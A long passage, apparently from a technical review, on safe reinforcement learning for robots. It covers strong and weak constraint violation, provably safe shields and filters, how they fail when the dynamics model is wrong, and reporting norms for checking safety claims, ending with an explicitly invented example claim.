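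Strong violation also involves averaging, because it uses each policy's expected cost. The best safe policy in the example takes the shortcut with probability one half. If it makes that choice once per episode, about half of its episodes have a cost of 35 and the rest have a cost of 15, as with the alternating algorithm. Its strong violation is still zero, because its expected cost is 25 in every episode. A bound on strong violation therefore limits the use of unsafe policies, but not the number of unsafe episodes produced by a policy whose expected cost is within the limit.

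The argument against offsetting is strongest when each episode affects a different person. If an episode is one patient's treatment and the cost is the dose of a toxic drug, giving the next patient too little doesn't make up for giving this one too much. Müller et al. and Stradi et al. make a similar point about vehicles: driving very cautiously in one episode doesn't undo a crash in another. Swings in cost between episodes are also worse than a steady cost with the same average when harm rises faster than cost, as with a motor that overheats after 30 unsafe steps but not after 20.

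Müller and colleagues suggest that, in practice, a user could apply the strong definition to violations and the weak one to reward, since extra reward in one episode can reasonably make up for a shortfall in another. They found that relaxing the reward measure this way didn't improve their bounds.

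## Methods that promise no violations at all

Even a bound on strong violation allows an algorithm to use some unsafe policies while it learns. Provably safe methods promise that the robot will never enter an unsafe state, either during training or afterwards. A separate program, known as a filter or shield, checks each action the agent proposes and overrides any it can't prove safe, so safety doesn't depend on what the agent has learned.

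The filter's proof that no violations will occur relies on a model of how the robot moves, so the guarantee holds only if that model is right. CPO and Lagrangian methods don't use such a model.

### One step of a filter

Suppose a car is driving at 10 m/s towards a wall 18 m away. Once a second, the agent chooses an acceleration between −5 m/s² (full braking) and +2 m/s². At speed v the car needs v²/10 metres to stop, so at the moment it needs 10 m. The agent proposes to keep its speed, and the filter does the following:

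1. It predicts the next state. In one second the car will be 8 m from the wall, still at 10 m/s.
2. It checks whether the car could still stop from there. Stopping would take 10 m, so it couldn't.
3. It rejects the action and substitutes one that passes the check. Full braking, for example, would leave the car 10.5 m from the wall at 5 m/s, when it would need only 2.5 m to stop.

The rejected action would have made a later crash unavoidable, even though the car wouldn't have crashed within that second. The filter keeps the car inside the set of states from which it can still stop. Control theorists call such a set control-invariant because, from every state in it, at least one action keeps the system in the set.

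The guarantee follows by induction, because the car starts in the set and every action that passes the check keeps it there. Full braking always passes, because it shortens the stopping distance by exactly as much road as it uses. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) prove the general version in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their check must never accept an unsafe action, though it may reject some safe ones.

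Most robots have no simple formula for stopping distance, so model predictive shielding (MPS) uses simulation. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) describes how the shield simulates the proposed action and then a backup controller for a fixed number of steps. The shield accepts the action only if the backup brings the robot safely to a stable state. A backup that only stops the robot can leave it stuck in front of an obstacle, so Banerjee and colleagues added a planner that looks for a safe way around. On 13 tasks, their version overrode the agent 76% less often than ordinary MPS and earned 29% more reward.

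### Replacement, projection and masking

Krasowski and colleagues sort provably safe methods by how they handle unsafe actions. In the car example, any braking rate from about 0.83 to 5 m/s² is safe.

| Approach | What it does | Result for the car |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Swaps an unsafe action for a safe one, from a backup controller or at random | Brakes at 5, or at a random rate between 0.83 and 5 |
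| Projection | Picks the safe action closest to the proposed one | Brakes at 0.83 |
| Masking | Lets the agent choose only among safe actions | Brakes at whatever rate the agent picks between 0.83 and 5 |

They compared the three approaches on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum upright and stabilising a drone that moves in a vertical plane. They used five learning algorithms with ten seeds each. None of the provably safe methods violated a constraint, while the unfiltered algorithms still did after their training had settled. Replacement earned the most reward on average and overrode the agent less often than projection did. Adding a small penalty each time the filter intervened helped further. On the drone task, filtered agents trained with this penalty earned more reward than the average unfiltered agent.

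Small numerical errors sometimes left the projection program with no solution, and the method then had to fall back on an earlier solution or a backup controller. The car shows why this can happen. If it brakes at exactly 0.83 m/s², it ends up 8.4 m from the wall and needs 8.4 m to stop. Full braking is then the only safe action, so a rounding error is enough to leave the program with no solution.

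Masking is simple when the agent has a short list of actions. For continuous actions, the version Krasowski and colleagues propose requires the safe range to have the same centre as the full range. The car's safe range is entirely at the braking end, so this mask would have to shrink that range to rates between 0.83 and 2.17, which would exclude hard braking.

The absence of violations is good evidence that the filters worked as designed. It provides little evidence of how they would perform if the model were wrong, because the random disturbances in the drone test came from the same bounded set that the filter assumed.

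### A guarantee for an agile drone

Computing a control-invariant set directly takes far more computation as the number of state variables grows, and one standard method is impractical beyond about four variables. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, which Kai Yun, Zeyang Li and Navid Azizan of MIT released in June 2026, presents a method that avoids this calculation and can handle a drone with ten state variables.

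The method starts with a small region around a steady state, such as hovering, and a simple controller that provably keeps the robot in that region. A neural network then learns to bring the robot into the region from as many other states as possible. Together, the two controllers form the backup. At every step, the filter simulates the backup for one or two seconds. It then changes the agent's action as little as needed for the backup path to stay safe and end in the region.

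The learned part of the backup doesn't need a separate proof. If it fails from some state, the simulation shows the failure, and that state isn't in the safe set. A poor backup makes the safe set smaller, which lowers reward without reducing safety.

The theorem states that for any task policy,

x_k ∈ S and u_k ∈ U for every step k ≥ 0 and every start x_0 ∈ X_0,

where x_k is the state at step k, S is the set of safe states, u_k is the command that the robot carries out, U is the set of commands its motors can follow, and X_0 is the set of starting states. It assumes that:

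- the filter has an exact, deterministic model of the robot, in which commands enter linearly
- the small region and its controller meet their own proof conditions
- the backup can recover from every starting state
- the program enforces the safety conditions exactly

With further conditions on smoothness and a fast enough control rate, the guarantee also covers the time between steps.

The guarantee holds for any task policy, even an untrained one, so it is much stronger than CPO's. The last assumption leaves a small gap between the theorem and the code. The theorem requires the backup path to be safe at every instant, but the code checks a finite number of points along it and uses a solver with a small error tolerance.

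### The tests and their results

Both tasks reward the robot for following a path that is designed to leave the safe area. In the first, the path for a simulated vehicle swings 2.5 m to each side of the lane's centre, but the vehicle must stay within 1.8 m of the centre and within 60 degrees of straight ahead. In the second, the path for a drone is a vertical loop that peaks at 3.5 m, above the 3 m ceiling.

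Yun, Li and Azizan compared their method with seven others:

- SAC with a penalty of 1 for each unsafe step
- SAC with a penalty of 1,000
- SAC-Lagrangian
- CPO
- CBF-RL, which filters actions with a control barrier function, a formula that is positive inside the safe set and limits how fast the robot may approach its edge
- MPS
- their own method with a handwritten backup

The table covers the 10,000 test episodes per method described in the first section, 1,000 for each of ten seeds. For each seed, the team tested the policy on ten episodes at intervals during training and used the results to choose a saved version. The table gives the share of safe episodes, the safety rate of the worst seed, and the largest violation in any episode. Lane violations are measured as sideways distances.

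| Method | Lane: safe episodes | Lane: worst seed | Lane: largest violation | Drone: safe episodes | Drone: worst seed | Drone: largest violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, penalty 1 | 1.8% | 0% | 8.12 m | 47.3% | 0% | 0.62 m |
| SAC, penalty 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 0.004 m |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 30.0% | 0% | 1.03 m | 58.6% | 0% | 1.79 m |
| CPO | 64.2% | 0% | 76.94 m | 70.0% | 0% | 2.41 m |
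| CBF-RL | 100% | 100% | 0 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| MPS | 97.8% | 96.8% | 0.67 m | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| New method, handwritten backup | 100% | 100% | 0 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| New method, learned backup | 100% | 100% | 0 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The new method also followed the path more closely than any other method that had no violations. Its typical position error on the drone task was 0.59 m, compared with 1.34 m for the handwritten backup and 1.99 m for MPS. The learned backup could recover from 84% of the states relevant to the loop and the handwritten one from 60%, so the filter needed to intervene less often.

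CPO kept 70% of drone episodes safe overall, but at least one of its ten policies hit the ceiling in every episode.

MPS is the most surprising entry because it is also supposed to be provably safe. Yun, Li and Azizan suggest that its lane violations come from chattering, which is rapid switching between the agent and the backup. But switching alone shouldn't break the guarantee, because every later state is recoverable if the simulation is exact, the stable region is safe, and the vehicle starts in a recoverable state. At least one of those conditions probably failed. The starting states may be the cause, because the team accepted only those from which their own backup could recover, and MPS used a different backup. No published test has checked this explanation.

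The team also switched off the filter on their best drone policy. The drone then flew above the ceiling in all 1,000 episodes, by an average of 0.49 m at its highest point. The policy had learned to rely on the filter, so it is unsafe to deploy without it. When they added the filter to a policy trained without any safety constraint, every episode was safe. Training with the filter reduced the tracking errors by 41% to 45%.

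### What 10,000 clean episodes show

On the lane task, SAC with the large penalty has the same safety record as the new method, although it has no guarantee. Ten clean runs cannot rule out that up to 26% of runs are unsafe (see the section on seeds). The same test of the new method would support no stronger conclusion by itself, so its guarantee for any further seed comes from the theorem.

When a theorem supports a method's safety claim, the test episodes mainly check that the code implements the method correctly. A mistake in the filter, such as a wrong sign or a loose solver setting, could well have caused violations in 10,000 episodes. But the episodes were very similar to each other. The simulated drone has no random disturbances, it always follows the same loop, and its starting positions vary by only 0.1 m in each direction. A bug that appears only in unusual states could easily have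 gone undetected.

The team also ran the drone task with two added walls and again had no violations with ten seeds. All ten policies shared one backup controller, so this was closer to one test of a filter with ten agents than to ten independent tests.

If the assumptions hold, most of the problems in the earlier sections can't cause violations here. An unlucky seed, a bad learning rate or a poorly chosen checkpoint can still produce a robot that does its task badly, but the filter stops it from doing anything unsafe. These methods don't rely on a multiplier to set the right penalty for violations, and safe episodes don't offset unsafe ones.

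Violations can still come from errors in the model, the sensors or the filter's own code. The filter has to know where the robot is, so Krasowski and colleagues point out that a provably safe system needs a perception system with proven error bounds. The guarantee also depends on how "unsafe" is defined, and many definitions exclude collisions that other road users cause and the robot can't avoid.

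### When the model is wrong

In the car example, the filter would accept gentle braking at 1 m/s². After one second the car would be 8.5 m from the wall at 9 m/s, and it would need 8.1 m to stop. But if the road is wet and full braking gives only 4 m/s², the car would need 10.1 m and would hit the wall at about 3.6 m/s. The filter's calculations would have been correct for the braking it assumed, but a filter that assumed 4 m/s² would have rejected the action.

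Delays have a similar effect. If the filter receives a position reading that is half a second old, the car is already 5 m closer to the wall than the reading shows. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023) builds shields that allow for a known delay and tests them in a driving simulator. In those tests, the car braked earlier when delays were longer, and it never violated the specification. The pedestrian shield assumes that people move no faster than 2 m/s, so the guarantee wouldn't cover someone running for a bus at 4 m/s.

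The clearest failure on real hardware comes from a deliberate test. In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) let a drone learn to control its height while a filter was meant to keep it between floor and ceiling. The filter allowed for disturbances up to a bound estimated from flight data. When they switched on a fan that the model didn't include, the drone repeatedly struck the ground with the filter alone protecting it.

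Other flights with barrier-function filters went better. These filters are of the same general type, although the experiments weren't tests of reinforcement learning:

- In *Safe Quadrotor Navigation using Composite Control Barrier Functions* (2025), a drone flew through a hallway full of obstacles without breaking any of the original constraints. The barrier value still dipped slightly below zero at times, which the theory rules out, and the paper attributes this to modelling errors and changing observations.
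- In *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations of Continuous-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2024), a drone briefly left its safe set before the filter brought it back. The paper suggests an inaccurate model or too long a gap between control steps as the cause.
- In *How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function* (2023), two drones avoided a walking robot. The paper warns that model errors could make its filter unsafe on a real system, but reports no major problem in these flights.

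These demonstrations are too few to give a failure rate. They suggest that small model errors tend to cause small violations, which a safety margin could absorb, while a large unmodelled force can make the filter fail completely. The MIT method hasn't been tested under either condition, because its simulator used the same equations as the filter. Yun, Li and Azizan leave hardware, uncertain dynamics and camera-based constraints to future work.

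### Checking the assumptions separately

Defenders of provably safe methods can reply that a conditional guarantee is still useful because engineers can test its conditions directly. For example, they can measure the car's braking on wet and dry roads without training an agent, and the result applies to every policy the filter supervises. Each new policy from a Lagrangian method, by contrast, needs its own safety test.

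Krasowski and colleagues recommend conformance checking, which tests whether the model allows for everything in recordings of the real system. This handles ordinary model error well, but it covers only the recorded conditions. The drone's model would have passed if nobody had flown the drone near a fan.

The filter can also check its model during operation. Fisac and colleagues added a program that, during flight, compared the measured disturbance with the assumed bound. When the probability that the bound still held fell below a threshold, a safe controller took over from the learning agent. With this check, the drone backed away from the fan's airflow and stayed safe. The guarantee is weaker than the original theorem's because the check covers only the drone's current state, as checking the whole relevant region was too slow to do in flight. The alternative, assuming a much wider bound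 from the start, can shrink the set of safe states to nothing.

When no reliable model exists, a program can learn one from data, but the safety guarantee is then only probabilistic. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) guarantees safety with a probability of at least 98% in its experiments. On one version of a pole-balancing task, its shielded agent was safe in every test episode but earned a reward of 31, while CPO was safe in 98% of episodes and earned 152. The shield also kept a hopping robot perfectly safe, but it did so by overriding the agent at every step.

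*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a shield that updates its model as the agent explores. The experiments covered 21 configurations, each repeated 100 times. In most environments, the shield allowed about as many violations as one that had the true model from the start. This is encouraging for learned models, but both shields allowed some violations.

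Methods without a model can aim for zero violations but can't promise it in the same way. *SB-TRPO* sets the cost limit to zero and proves that cost converges to zero when a safe policy exists. The proof covers an idealised update in tasks with finitely many states. It also allows violations during training, so training has to take place in a simulator or somewhere accidents do no harm.

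## Reporting norms that would make safety claims checkable

People found most of the problems in the earlier cases by retraining an algorithm, reading its code or working backwards from a published average. Readers could find many of them with far less effort if papers reported a few more numbers, most of which researchers can calculate from data they already have.

### What papers report now

McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed reporting practices in a neighbouring field, the use of deep reinforcement learning (the kind that uses neural networks) for computer security tasks such as detecting intrusions or defending a network. They covered 66 papers from 2018 to 2025. Each came from a leading venue or had more than ten citations a year, so the sample may well make the field look better than it is. Two reviewers separately checked every paper for 11 pitfalls. They agreed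 on 81.5% of their judgements and gave papers the benefit of the doubt in unclear cases.

| Pitfall | Papers with it in full | Papers with it in part | Total share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't show that training had settled | 28 | 19 | 71% |
| Leaves out settings | 21 | 24 | 68% |
| Doesn't examine variation between runs | 38 | 6 | 67% |
| Ignores that the agent sees only part of the situation | 20 | 20 | 61% |
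| Leaves part of the task undefined | 4 | 35 | 59% |
| Ignores that the task changes over time | 23 | 13 | 55% |
| Doesn't separate what the agent learned from what the set-up gave it | 15 | 18 | 50% |
| Doesn't justify the use of reinforcement learning | 8 | 21 | 44% |
| Tests in an oversimplified environment | 12 | 15 | 41% |
| Models the task incorrectly | 17 | 6 | 35% |
| Relies on assumptions that fail in practice | 10 | 9 | 29% |

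Every paper had at least two pitfalls. The average was 5.8 per paper if partial cases count as whole ones, and about three if only full cases count. The pitfall with the most full cases was variation between runs, with 38 papers that didn't discuss multiple runs at all.

McFadden and colleagues also ran experiments to show how the pitfalls can affect results. In a simulated network-defence game where a perfect score is zero, agents that moved before the attacker during training scored −17.2 in that order and −72.7 when the attacker moved first. Agents trained against one attacker scored −19.0 against it and −104.1 against another. In a different task, an agent that chose actions at random achieved much of the trained agents' performance, so most of that performance came from the set-up.

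One of their experiments is less convincing. When they gave an agent a more precise description of its situation, its success rate over 20 runs rose from 75.2% to 85.3%. They call this improvement significant, but the 95% intervals run from 59% to 91% and from 77% to 94%. The difference is about 10 points, give or take 18, so chance could explain it.

McFadden and colleagues recommend at least five runs per method, and 20 or 50 for stronger claims. Five is too few for a safety claim, because five runs without a violation are still compatible with an algorithm that violates its limit in 45% of runs.

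Papers on safe learning also vary a lot in what they report. The table below includes six papers discussed in earlier sections and two others. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) trains simulated humanoids to walk within limits on speed, joint torque and muscle use, and also uses Safety-Gymnasium tasks. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) presents IP3O, a penalty method that also gives the agent a small bonus for staying below the limit.

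| Paper | Seeds | How the main results give cost | Cost limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemingui and colleagues | 3 | Average and standard deviation | At least two |
| Spoor and colleagues | 10 | Average and standard deviation | Two per task |
| Tetteh and Fleming | 3 | Average and worst tenth of episodes | 25 |
| *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* | 10 | Share of safe episodes, worst seed, largest violation | No violation allowed |
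| *CRAX* | 10 | Average and 95% interval | 25, with 15 and 35 for one method |
| *CSPO* | 5 | Interquartile mean and 95% interval | 25, with others on one task |
| Milosevic and colleagues | 3 for walking | Interquartile mean over all tasks and seeds | 25 in Safety-Gymnasium |
| Hazra and colleagues | Not given | Curves and summary charts | 25, with others on two tasks |

The eight papers are a convenience sample, so they can't show how common each practice is. Only one reports the result from its worst seed in its main results. At least three, *CRAX*, *CSPO* and the IP3O paper, link to public code.

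### Every run, not just their average

A results table should give the final average cost of every run, or at least the number of runs that exceeded the cost limit and the cost of the worst run. Readers would then see when a safe average includes an unsafe policy, as in the three-seed results from Chemingui and colleagues. Reporting this takes one line per method and no extra training.

The interquartile mean, which Agarwal and colleagues recommended for reward, makes this norm more urgent. To calculate it, researchers discard the lowest and highest quarters of the results and average the rest. That makes sense for game scores, where one freak run can distort an average, but when researchers measure cost, the freak run may matter most.

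Suppose the cost limit is 25 and eight runs end with average costs of 8, 12, 15, 18, 20, 22, 70 and 90. The interquartile mean leaves out 8, 12, 70 and 90.

| Summary | Value | Verdict at a limit of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean | 31.9 | Violation |
| Interquartile mean | 18.75 | Safe |
| Violating runs | 2 of 8 | A quarter of the policies are unsafe |
| Worst run | 90 | More than three times the limit |

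The interquartile mean discards both violating runs, so it would still be 18.75 if their costs were 700 and 900. Because violating runs always have the highest costs, trimming removes all of them whenever they make up a quarter of the runs or fewer, and the result then can't exceed the limit.

By this measure, the algorithm in *CSPO* met the limit of 25 on all nine tasks, with costs between 4.8 and 24.5 over five seeds and the last 100 rounds of training. If the five seeds were pooled before trimming, a run that stayed above the limit throughout would be left out of the reported cost. Reporting the cost for each seed would show whether this happened.

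Milosevic and colleagues pool results across eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks as well as across seeds, so the trimming could remove two whole tasks. They report more informative results in the text than in the pooled figure. Neither of their methods met the cost limit on the point robot's goal task after a million steps, and one did after three million, with a cost of 23.3 ± 11.4. If 11.4 is the standard deviation between runs and the costs are roughly normal, about 44% of runs would still exceed the limit of 25.

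### The costliest episodes

For each run, a paper should report the share of test episodes that exceeded the cost limit and the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes. Readers could then identify policies that are safe only on average, like the CPO policies that Tetteh and Fleming tested.

A tail average also shows how a policy's cost is spread across episodes. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) reports the average cost over all test episodes and over the highest-cost half. For CPO on the point robot's goal task, these were 42.6 and 85.2. Since cost is never negative and the second figure is exactly twice the first, the lower-cost half of the episodes must have had no cost. For a Lagrangian version of SAC on the circle task, the figures were 182.4 and 202.3, so even the lower-cost half averaged about 162. Someone fixing the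 CPO policy would look for rare situations that go badly wrong, whereas the SAC policy is unsafe nearly everywhere.

Papers need to report the number of test episodes next to the tail average. Eckel and colleagues used ten episodes per policy on these tasks. That is enough for a rough average over the worst half of them, but the worst tenth would be a single episode.

### Harm during training

If the robot learns in the real world, the cost of the final policy isn't enough. The *CRAX* team measure the excess cost over a whole run:

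CumViol = 1 / (d · (T₁ − T₀)) · ∫ max(C(t) − d, 0) dt

Here C(t) is the measured cost per episode after t steps, d is the limit, and the integral runs from the start of training, T₀, to its end, T₁. The result is the average excess as a fraction of the limit. The robot that alternates between costs of 35 and 15 exceeds the limit of 25 by 10 half the time. Its average excess is therefore 5, and its cumulative violation is 5/25 = 0.2. A robot with a steady cost of 25 has the same cost rate but a cumulative violation of 0.

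Measuring cumulative violation during training changes how some methods compare. In the final results, P3O earned the most reward among the safe methods in eight of the 24 combinations of task and difficulty, and no other method led in as many. But during training on the easiest levels, P3O had a higher cumulative violation than PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID or FOCOPS on every task except the circle task. On a humanoid running task, its average excess over the limit was larger than the limit itself. PPO-Lagrangian and PPO-PID also broke the limit there during training, and all of them met it at the end.

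Researchers should calculate cumulative violation for each run before averaging across runs. Suppose one run has a cost of 50 throughout training and another has a cost of 0. Averaging the two curves first gives a constant 25 and a cumulative violation of 0. Calculating the violation for each run first gives 1 and 0, which average to 0.5. The measure also divides by the length of training, so early harm looks smaller in a longer run, as it does with the cost rate. Publishing the total excess as well would solve that.

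*CSPO* adds two simpler measures. Violation frequency is the share of training rounds with an average cost above the limit, and time to safety is the number of rounds it takes to get back below it. Violation frequency leaves out the first 30% of training. That is reasonable for judging whether an algorithm eventually stays within the limit, but a robot that learns in a real room may do the most damage in those early rounds.

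None of these measures shows whether unsafe steps come singly or in a row. Eckel and colleagues compare two paths with similar total costs, one with eight unsafe steps in a row and the other with at most three. Their measure divides the longest unsafe streak in each episode by the episode's length, takes the highest value in each batch of episodes, and averages those values over batches. In their experiments, they averaged only the worst tenth of batches, separately for each third of training.

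On one navigation task with 50-step episodes, CPO and WCSAC, a version of SAC that limits tail cost, both had a cost rate of 0.11. In the last third of training, the longest streak of costly steps covered 20% of an episode for CPO (about 10 steps) and 50% for WCSAC (about 25). If harm builds up over consecutive steps, as when a motor overheats, CPO was much safer during training than WCSAC, despite their equal cost rates. However, CPO's final policies averaged a cost of 8.3, above the limit of 5, while WCSAC's had almost no cost.

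A short streak can also mean that the agent has learned to break the rule quickly. On the same task, TRPO-Lagrangian drove straight through the forbidden zone, with a cost of 9 per episode, and had even shorter streaks than CPO. The measure also depends on batch size, because the worst of ten episodes is usually worse than a single episode. CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian collected ten episodes per batch and the SAC methods collected one, so the comparison probably understates CPO's advantage.

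Dividing safety measures by episode length helps when a robot can fall over and end the episode early. On a hopping task, TRPO-Lagrangian had a lower cost per episode early in training than SAC-LB, a method with a smooth penalty near the limit, but it also fell much sooner. Its longest unsafe streaks took up 85% of the episode length, compared with 76% for SAC-LB. Reporting the average episode length next to the cost would also alert readers to the early falls.

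### The conditions of the test

The remaining norms concern the choices around a cost figure. Each would have exposed a problem from an earlier section.

| What to publish | Failure it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Results for every method at two or three cost limits, with the cost of an unconstrained agent | A ranking that changes with the limit, or a limit so loose that it has no effect |
| Progress on the task beside cost | A robot that is safe because it does very little |
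| The number of settings tried for each method | A method that wins because its rivals kept their default settings |
| The rule for choosing a checkpoint, and its cost on new episodes | A policy that passed its test by luck |
| Environment version, episode length and the code that counts cost | An easier or harder test under a familiar name |
| Each assumption of a theorem, next to what the program does | A guarantee that doesn't cover the program |

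Progress is easiest to interpret in the task's own units, such as goals reached. In an example episode from *CRAX*, an agent trained with CRPO, a method that alternates between increasing reward and satisfying the safety constraint, reached 31 goals while avoiding most hazards. Plain PPO reached 33 but drove straight through them, so the safer behaviour meant only two fewer goals. Ranking methods only by how often they met the safety limit would favour PPO-Lagrangian, which met it in 96% of the benchmark's 24 combinations of task and difficulty but was the best safe method in only two.

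Tuning matters because new methods often have their own safety setting. In IP3O, this setting controls a bonus, and higher values favour safety. Hazra and colleagues set it to 0.5 for running tasks, 0.1 for Safety-Gymnasium and 1.0 for Bullet-Safety-Gym. They acknowledge that at 0.1 the policy frequently exceeded its limit and earned much better rewards as a result. The algorithm in *CSPO* also has a setting that takes one value for running and another for navigation. Adjusting a method to the task is legitimate if every rival gets the same number of tuning attempts, and the paper should publish that number.

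Milosevic and colleagues clearly state how they chose checkpoints for the walking tasks. Every 200,000 steps, they tested each run on ten episodes and measured how closely its gait matched human data. For each method, they chose the step with the best average over all three seeds and reported the average and standard deviation across seeds at that step. This is stricter than picking the best checkpoint of each run separately. But a run of 100 million steps has 500 checkpoints to choose from, so the chosen one should still be tested on new episodes.

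The IP3O paper shows why theorems need a line-by-line comparison with the code. The algorithm's bonus for staying below the limit flattens out but never quite stops growing, so the theorem assumes a cut-off, set by a small number h. The theorem's bound on the error includes the term |α log h|, where α is the safety setting above. Hazra and colleagues left the cut-off out of their experiments because they didn't need it in practice. This is the same as setting h to zero, which makes |log h| infinite, so the bound guarantees nothing about the program they ran. The algorithm may still work well, but only the experiments can show that.

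Milosevic and colleagues disclose a similar mismatch. Their theory requires rewards that are never negative, but Safety-Gymnasium has negative ones. They describe the fixed amount they added to the reward during training to compensate.

### Checklists

Pineau and colleagues helped introduce a reproducibility checklist at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, in 2019. It asks authors for the range of settings they considered, the exact number of training runs, a definition of each measure, and an average with some indication of variation. The conference later required a broader checklist with every submission.

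The 2019 checklist would have caught the missing seed count in the IP3O paper, but a mean with error bars satisfies it and can still hide an unsafe run. For safety claims, the checklist would need a few more questions, starting with how many runs violated the constraint and what the cost of the worst one was.

Evidence that checklists work is limited. Pineau and colleagues reported that about three quarters of accepted papers at the 2019 conference linked to code, up from about half the year before. The conference also introduced a policy that year encouraging authors to submit code, so we can't attribute the whole increase to the checklist. More code also doesn't prove that more results can be reproduced. Testing that would require reproducing a sample of papers from before and after the change.

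A checklist can also become a formality, since authors can tick "yes" without much thought and reviewers rarely have time to check. The audit of security papers suggests that even honest disclosure often changes little. Of the 15 papers that fully failed to separate the agent's contribution from the set-up's, six acknowledged the problem but did nothing to resolve it. Six of the 19 papers with unrealistic assumptions also acknowledged them.

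Safety claims would be easier to check if reporting checklists asked for numbers. Researchers can answer "Did you run multiple seeds?" with a tick, but "How many of your runs ended above the limit?" requires a figure that anyone with the code can check. Acknowledging a problem also helps, even if nobody fixes it, because readers can then give the claim less weight.

### The cost of doing this

The most common objection to requiring more runs is computing time. This objection is weaker for fast simulators such as *CRAX*, but others are still slow. Milosevic and colleagues' most detailed humanoid, which has 90 muscles, took about 36 hours to train once. At that speed, the 29 violation-free runs needed to rule out a 10% share of violating runs would take about six weeks on a single GPU, for one method on one task.

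Extra seeds, limits and tuning need computing time, but most of the other norms don't. Three runs already produce three final costs, three training curves and a worst case. A team with computing time for only three runs should publish all of that and make a smaller claim, for example that the method met its limit in all three. That result is still compatible with up to 63% of runs violating the limit.

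Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) argue in *Benchmarking Is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research* that a rigorous comparison of algorithms often takes more computing time than researchers have, and that the field relies too much on benchmarks. They want researchers to also run experiments that investigate how an algorithm behaves instead of how it ranks.

Several benchmarks have measured how far CPO exceeds its limit, but none isolated the cause. A small experiment that gave CPO exact cost estimates on a simple task could show whether estimation errors explain the violations, and it would need far less computing than another comparison of twelve algorithms. Someone about to deploy a policy would still need a count of failures, because knowing why an algorithm fails doesn't tell them how often it does.

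### Algorithms that return the same policy

Another approach is to make the algorithm less variable, so that readers can learn more from a few runs. Under one theoretical definition, an algorithm is replicable if two runs with the same random seed but different data return the same policy with high probability.

*List Replicable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses another definition of replicability, because no algorithm can return one fixed policy every time, even on simple problems. Its algorithm returns a policy from a short list with high probability, and the list depends only on the task. A stricter version also limits the sequences of policies that the agent tries while it learns, which matters if training itself can do harm.

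Ordinary algorithms pick the action with the highest estimated value, so when two actions are almost equally good, a little noise determines the choice. Zhang and colleagues treat nearly equal actions as tied and take whichever comes first in a fixed order. They also draw the tolerance for a tie at random, so that the gap between two actions is rarely so close to the tolerance that noise changes whether they count as tied.

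The list is short only compared with the number of possible policies. Its length grows as |S|²|A|H², where |S| is the number of states, |A| the number of actions and H the number of steps per episode. Ignoring constants, the list for the toy task from the section on regret, with five of each, would contain 3,125 policies, or 78,125 sequences under the stricter definition. The task has about 3 × 10¹⁷ possible policies. Zhang and colleagues also prove that any algorithm with a sufficiently small error needs at least nine.

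The replicable algorithms need more data. The number of samples they need grows with a power of 1/δ, where δ is the permitted chance of failure, while for ordinary algorithms of this type it grows with the logarithm of 1/δ. Cutting δ from 10% to 0.1% triples the logarithm but multiplies 1/δ by 100. The theorems also cover only tasks with finitely many states, although Zhang and colleagues found that their way of breaking ties made some neural-network agents more stable too.

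Replicability would make a safety test more informative, because the policy that passed would be more likely to be the one the next user gets. But these algorithms have no cost limit, and one that reliably returned the same unsafe policy would still count as replicable.

### A claim rewritten

A typical safety claim might read: "Our method satisfies the safety constraint on the goal task and outperforms earlier methods." Here is a version that follows these norms, for an imaginary algorithm with invented results:

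> On the easiest version of the point robot's goal task, where each step inside a hazard adds 1 to the cost, 27 of 30 runs produced a final policy with an average cost within the limit of 25. The worst policy averaged 61. These results are compatible with up to 24% of runs exceeding the limit. Seven runs exceeded a limit of 10, and one exceeded a limit of 50. Each policy was tested on 1,000 new episodes, with actions sampled from the policy. Across all policies, 18% of episodes had a cost above 25, and the tenth of episodes with the highest costs averaged 96. During training, the average excess was 0.3 times the limit, and the longest unsafe streak lasted 140 of an episode's 1,000 steps. The robot reached 14 goals per episode, compared with 19 for plain PPO, which had an average cost of 52. The method reached more goals than PPO-Lagrangian at limits of 25 and 50, but fewer at 10. Both methods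 were tuned by comparing 20 settings on separate seeds, and all figures for trained policies are for the last policy of each run. The published code includes the exact version of the task. The convergence theorem assumes finitely many states and exact cost estimates, but the program has neither, so the safety claim rests on these 30 runs.
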